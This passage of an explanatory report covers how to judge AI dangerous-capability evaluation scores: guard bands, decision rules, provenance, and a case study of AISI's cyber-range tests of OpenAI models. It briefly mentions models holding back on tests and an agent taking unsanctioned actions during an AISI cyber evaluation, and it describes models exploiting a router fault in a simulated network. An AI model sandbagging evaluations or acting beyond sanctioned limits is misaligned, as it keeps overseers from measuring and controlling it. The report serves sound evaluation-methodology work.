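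1. **Write down the claim and the decision it should support.** "The model solved 92 of 200 tasks" is a claim about a test. "The model can't help anyone carry out an attack" is a much larger claim, and it needs evidence that the tasks track the danger.
2. **Find the original result.** Follow each copy back to the organisation that ran the model, and check that the number and the metric are still the same.
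3. **Check who controls it.** Fill in the control map, starting with anyone who could have discarded runs.
4. **Match the versions** of the model, tasks, harness and grader to the ones the decision is about.
5. **Look for corrections.** Search the operator's changelog, the notes beside the table and the open issues in the code repository. Developers' documents can change too, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has its own change log.
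6. **Compare the uncertainty with the threshold**, using a rule that someone fixed before the test.
7. **Accept the score, ask for more evidence or reject it.** Record the reason and the date, so that a later correction can reopen the decision.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong with unreleased models, because several versions can share a name. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and reported that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer saved version of the same name later finished it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed an industrial control test that no earlier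 model had passed, so anyone quoting a score for "Mythos Preview" should say which version produced it.

Asking for more evidence often means running more tests. AISI has published optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation going where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. A developer using such a tool should fix the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise, the developer could stop testing when the score happens to be on the side of the threshold they prefer.

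### Findings that should stop the process

| Finding | Why the score can't support the decision | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can locate the original result | A copy may have the wrong model, metric or number | A link to the original record |
| The score belongs to another version of the model | Later training may have changed what the model can do | A new test, or evidence that the versions perform alike |
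| Enough runs are ungraded to cross the threshold | The true total could be on either side | Grading or rerunning them |
| The operator has confirmed an error that could change the decision, but published no new score | The size of the error is unknown | A re-grade |
| An interested party could have hidden runs | The score may be the most convenient of several | An outside check of declared runs against the computing logs |
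| Someone chose the threshold or decision rule after seeing the score | A suitable rule can make almost any score pass | A new test under a rule fixed first |
| The model shows signs of holding back | A low score may hide a high ability | Further tests, ideally with access to the model's internal workings |

Some faults cast doubt only on high scores or only on low ones. If a model saw the questions in training, a high score is weak evidence of ability, but a low score is still informative because seeing the questions should have helped. If a model shows signs of holding back, a low score is doubtful, but a high score is still evidence of ability.

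Rejecting a score doesn't show whether the model is safe. The decision goes back to whatever default applied before the test. That default should be cautious, or a developer could escape a duty by running a test so badly that nobody can use the result.

### Decision rules and guard bands

A laboratory's customers often want a verdict as well as a number. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) explain how accredited laboratories should write a decision rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty.

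ILAC uses the term tolerance limit (TL) for the limit in the original requirement, which is 50% in the 92-of-200 case. The laboratory may apply a stricter limit to the measured result, called the acceptance limit (AL). The gap between them is the guard band:

w = |TL − AL|

With no guard band, a result just inside the limit has nearly a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. Many laboratories set the guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty U, the figure after the ± sign. For the developer's test, U came to 10 percentage points when all 200 runs reached the grader. ILAC's options would work out as follows:

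| Guard band | Score needed to clear the model | Most tasks it may solve | Chance of wrongly clearing a model at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 50% | 99 | Up to 50% |
| 0.83 U | 41.7% or less | 83 | 5% |
| U | 40% or less | 80 | 2.5% |
| 1.5 U | 35% or less | 70 | 0.16% |

With a guard band of 10 points, the developer's score of 46% is too high to clear the model. The score is 0.8 standard uncertainties below the 50% threshold, so there is about a 21% chance that the true value is 50% or more. Like the percentages in the table, that estimate assumes normally distributed errors. It uses no other information about the model.

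The 46% result is inconclusive, but laboratories could report it in three ways. It passes under a rule with no guard band and fails under a two-outcome rule with a 10-point guard band. ILAC also describes a four-outcome rule, under which 46% would be a "conditional pass" because it is below the threshold but inside the guard band. "Inconclusive" is a better label for a safety decision because people may remember a conditional pass as a pass.

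The verdict depends on the rule, so ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement. An outsider should set the guard band, or at least decide which sources of uncertainty it has to cover, because a developer could shrink it by leaving some out. In the earlier example, if the developer counted only the 1.2 points of variation between repeated runs, the guard band would be only 2.4 points and the model would pass.

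Guard bands also produce false alarms. A model whose true score was 35% would fail to clear the 40% limit about 16% of the time. According to a JCGM guide quoted by ILAC, two-outcome rules that reduce the consumer's risk always increase the producer's. Here the public corresponds to the consumer and the developer to the producer.

A developer with an inconclusive score can try to narrow the range, but this may cost more than adding the safeguards. To clear the model at 46%, it would have to reduce the uncertainty from ±10 points to ±4. Even with 800 tasks instead of 200, it would need to cut the combined uncertainty from the grader and harness from about 3.6 points to less than 1.

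### When the claim is that the model is dangerous

If the claim is that the model exceeds the threshold, the guard band goes above the threshold instead. With the same 10-point band, the model would have to score at least 60% (120 tasks) to establish the claim.

ILAC gives two examples of this reversed burden. Police issue a speeding ticket only if they are 99.9% certain the driver broke the limit, and an anti-doping laboratory adds a guard band of 1.645 standard uncertainties to the permitted level. The anti-doping guard band would put the limit in the AI example at 58.2%, or 117 tasks. The anti-doping rules use one fixed uncertainty for all laboratories, so an athlete's result doesn't depend on how precisely a particular laboratory measures.

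A safety policy needs to specify in advance what happens between 40% and 60%, where neither side has proved its claim. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it increased its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold. However, a regulator that wanted to fine a developer for releasing a dangerous model should have to meet the upper limit.

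The cautious default applies safeguards to some middle-range models that are harmless, which delays or restricts useful work. It is still usually the better choice where the safeguards are reversible, because a developer can remove them after a better test but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Three levels of requirement

The levels below are a proposal that combines laboratory rules, AEF-1 and lessons from cases such as HAL and FrontierMath. No law or standard sets them.

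| | General information | Purchasing | Training, release or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical decision | Which models to mention in an article | Which supplier to use | Whether a model needs stronger safeguards |
| Provenance | Original result, date and who ran the test | Also settings, harness, number of attempts and graded fraction | Also a list of all declared runs, with full logs open to a named outsider |
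| Versioning | Names and versions of the model and test | The model, provider and settings the buyer will use | A hash of the tested model; tasks, grader and decision rule fixed before the test |
| Custody | A dated copy of the page | Evidence that the questions have not leaked, or some private tasks of the buyer's own | A log of who saw the questions, an independent copy of the records and a secure test environment |
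| Independence | Owner and main funders disclosed | A second ranking whose operator the supplier doesn't pay | An outside evaluator free of the developer's control, and a partial repeat by another |

The right level of strictness depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A hospital buying a model to advise on drug doses should apply the strictest requirements to any claim about patients' safety, even though the decision is a purchase.

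Demanding the highest level everywhere would be wasteful. A reader of a news article loses little if the model ranked second is really third, and most buyers can switch suppliers. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so work on ordinary leaderboards would leave them less time to evaluate dangerous capabilities. The strictest rules would also exclude many university projects. When the stakes are low, keeping questions secret may not be worth the loss of outside scrutiny.

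At the highest level, the timing of a test matters as much as its quality. A developer may train a model further and use it internally long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version comes too late to inform these decisions. Such a test also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of the model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument. The argument is still sound, because a test result from November can't inform a training decision made in August. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum similarly asks companies to let evaluators assess their training, deployment and oversight practices as well as their models.

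Access to an AI company doesn't guarantee useful findings. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the US policy institute Brookings, makes this point and asks how to make the results useful, now that key AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and come away with little more than an impression. To produce evidence, the evaluator has to state a specific claim, run a check that could contradict it, and leave a record that others can examine.

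Some protections, such as the "double-blind" evaluations Google DeepMind is piloting, are too new to require. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents them as a way to build trust in proprietary benchmarks with cryptographically secure environments. For now, requiring a careful custodian is more realistic. The custodian also has to protect the outside world from the test. AISI reported that an agent took unsanctioned actions during one of its routine cyber evaluations. In October 2026, AISI described recent security changes to its tests and the work that remained.

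### A real case: the December 2026 cyber-range report

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a technical report on how well three OpenAI models could attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as the institute's hardest cyber range so far and says it has no deliberately planted way in.

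Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems, and had to recover the password hash of the research systems' main administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both newer models meet the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI defines two ways to reach that threshold. A model can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability.

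AISI is part of a UK government department and ran the test itself, so OpenAI did not grade its own models. But AISI depended on OpenAI for early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the system card on 17 November. Applying the result to the released model requires confirmation that the two versions perform alike. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result reflects their capabilities rather than what a member of the public can get them to do.

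An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. Even if that run counted as a failure, the model would have succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, so the missing result doesn't affect the decision.

A router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's description of the fault and lists other limits of the test. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security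 updates.

The statistical uncertainty is small by comparison. A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs probably has a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, at 95% confidence. A guard band cannot correct for the router fault, because more runs on the same faulty network would give the model the same advantage.

It helps to check whether each limit made the models look more or less capable. The router fault, missing defenders and disabled protections made the attack easier, so they weaken a claim that the models are dangerous. AISI noted that the models might have performed better with better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide, so these limits could have made them look weaker than they are. The effect of the network's small size is less clear, since real companies have more defenders but also more old systems and careless users.

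The verdict therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The two newer models are much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking this network | Accept | They succeeded in every completed run and it never did, which the router fault can't explain if all three models had it |
| They can carry out the whole attack from outside | Ask for more evidence | The fault let them skip the first stage |
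| They can break into a well-defended company unnoticed | Reject this test as proof | Nobody was watching for intruders |
| OpenAI should keep its precautions for Critical models | Accept | The company acts when it can't rule out the capability, and this result makes it harder to rule out |

A second evaluator's results help assess the other part of OpenAI's definition. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber capabilities. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, but none rated Elite. The results show a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't establish that the model can exploit flaws of every severity in many critical systems. The ratings are also a poor guide to how difficult challenges are for models, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%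 of the Hard challenges and 14% of the Easy ones.

Readers can check a good deal of this case because the dates, numbers of runs, starting conditions and main limits are public, as is OpenAI's definition of Critical. The system card also has a section on the other evaluations OpenAI relied on for its Critical assessment. But without the network and the run logs, readers have to trust that AISI declared every run, described the network accurately and found all the faults in its setup, and that OpenAI supplied the model it said it did. AISI disclosed an error that weakens its own headline result, which is a reason to trust the rest of its account but doesn't prove that account is right.

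AISI could settle the question about the first stage fairly cheaply by fixing the router and repeating all 12 runs. Zorz gives a median cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run, so the repeats would cost about $2,000 in model usage, plus staff time.
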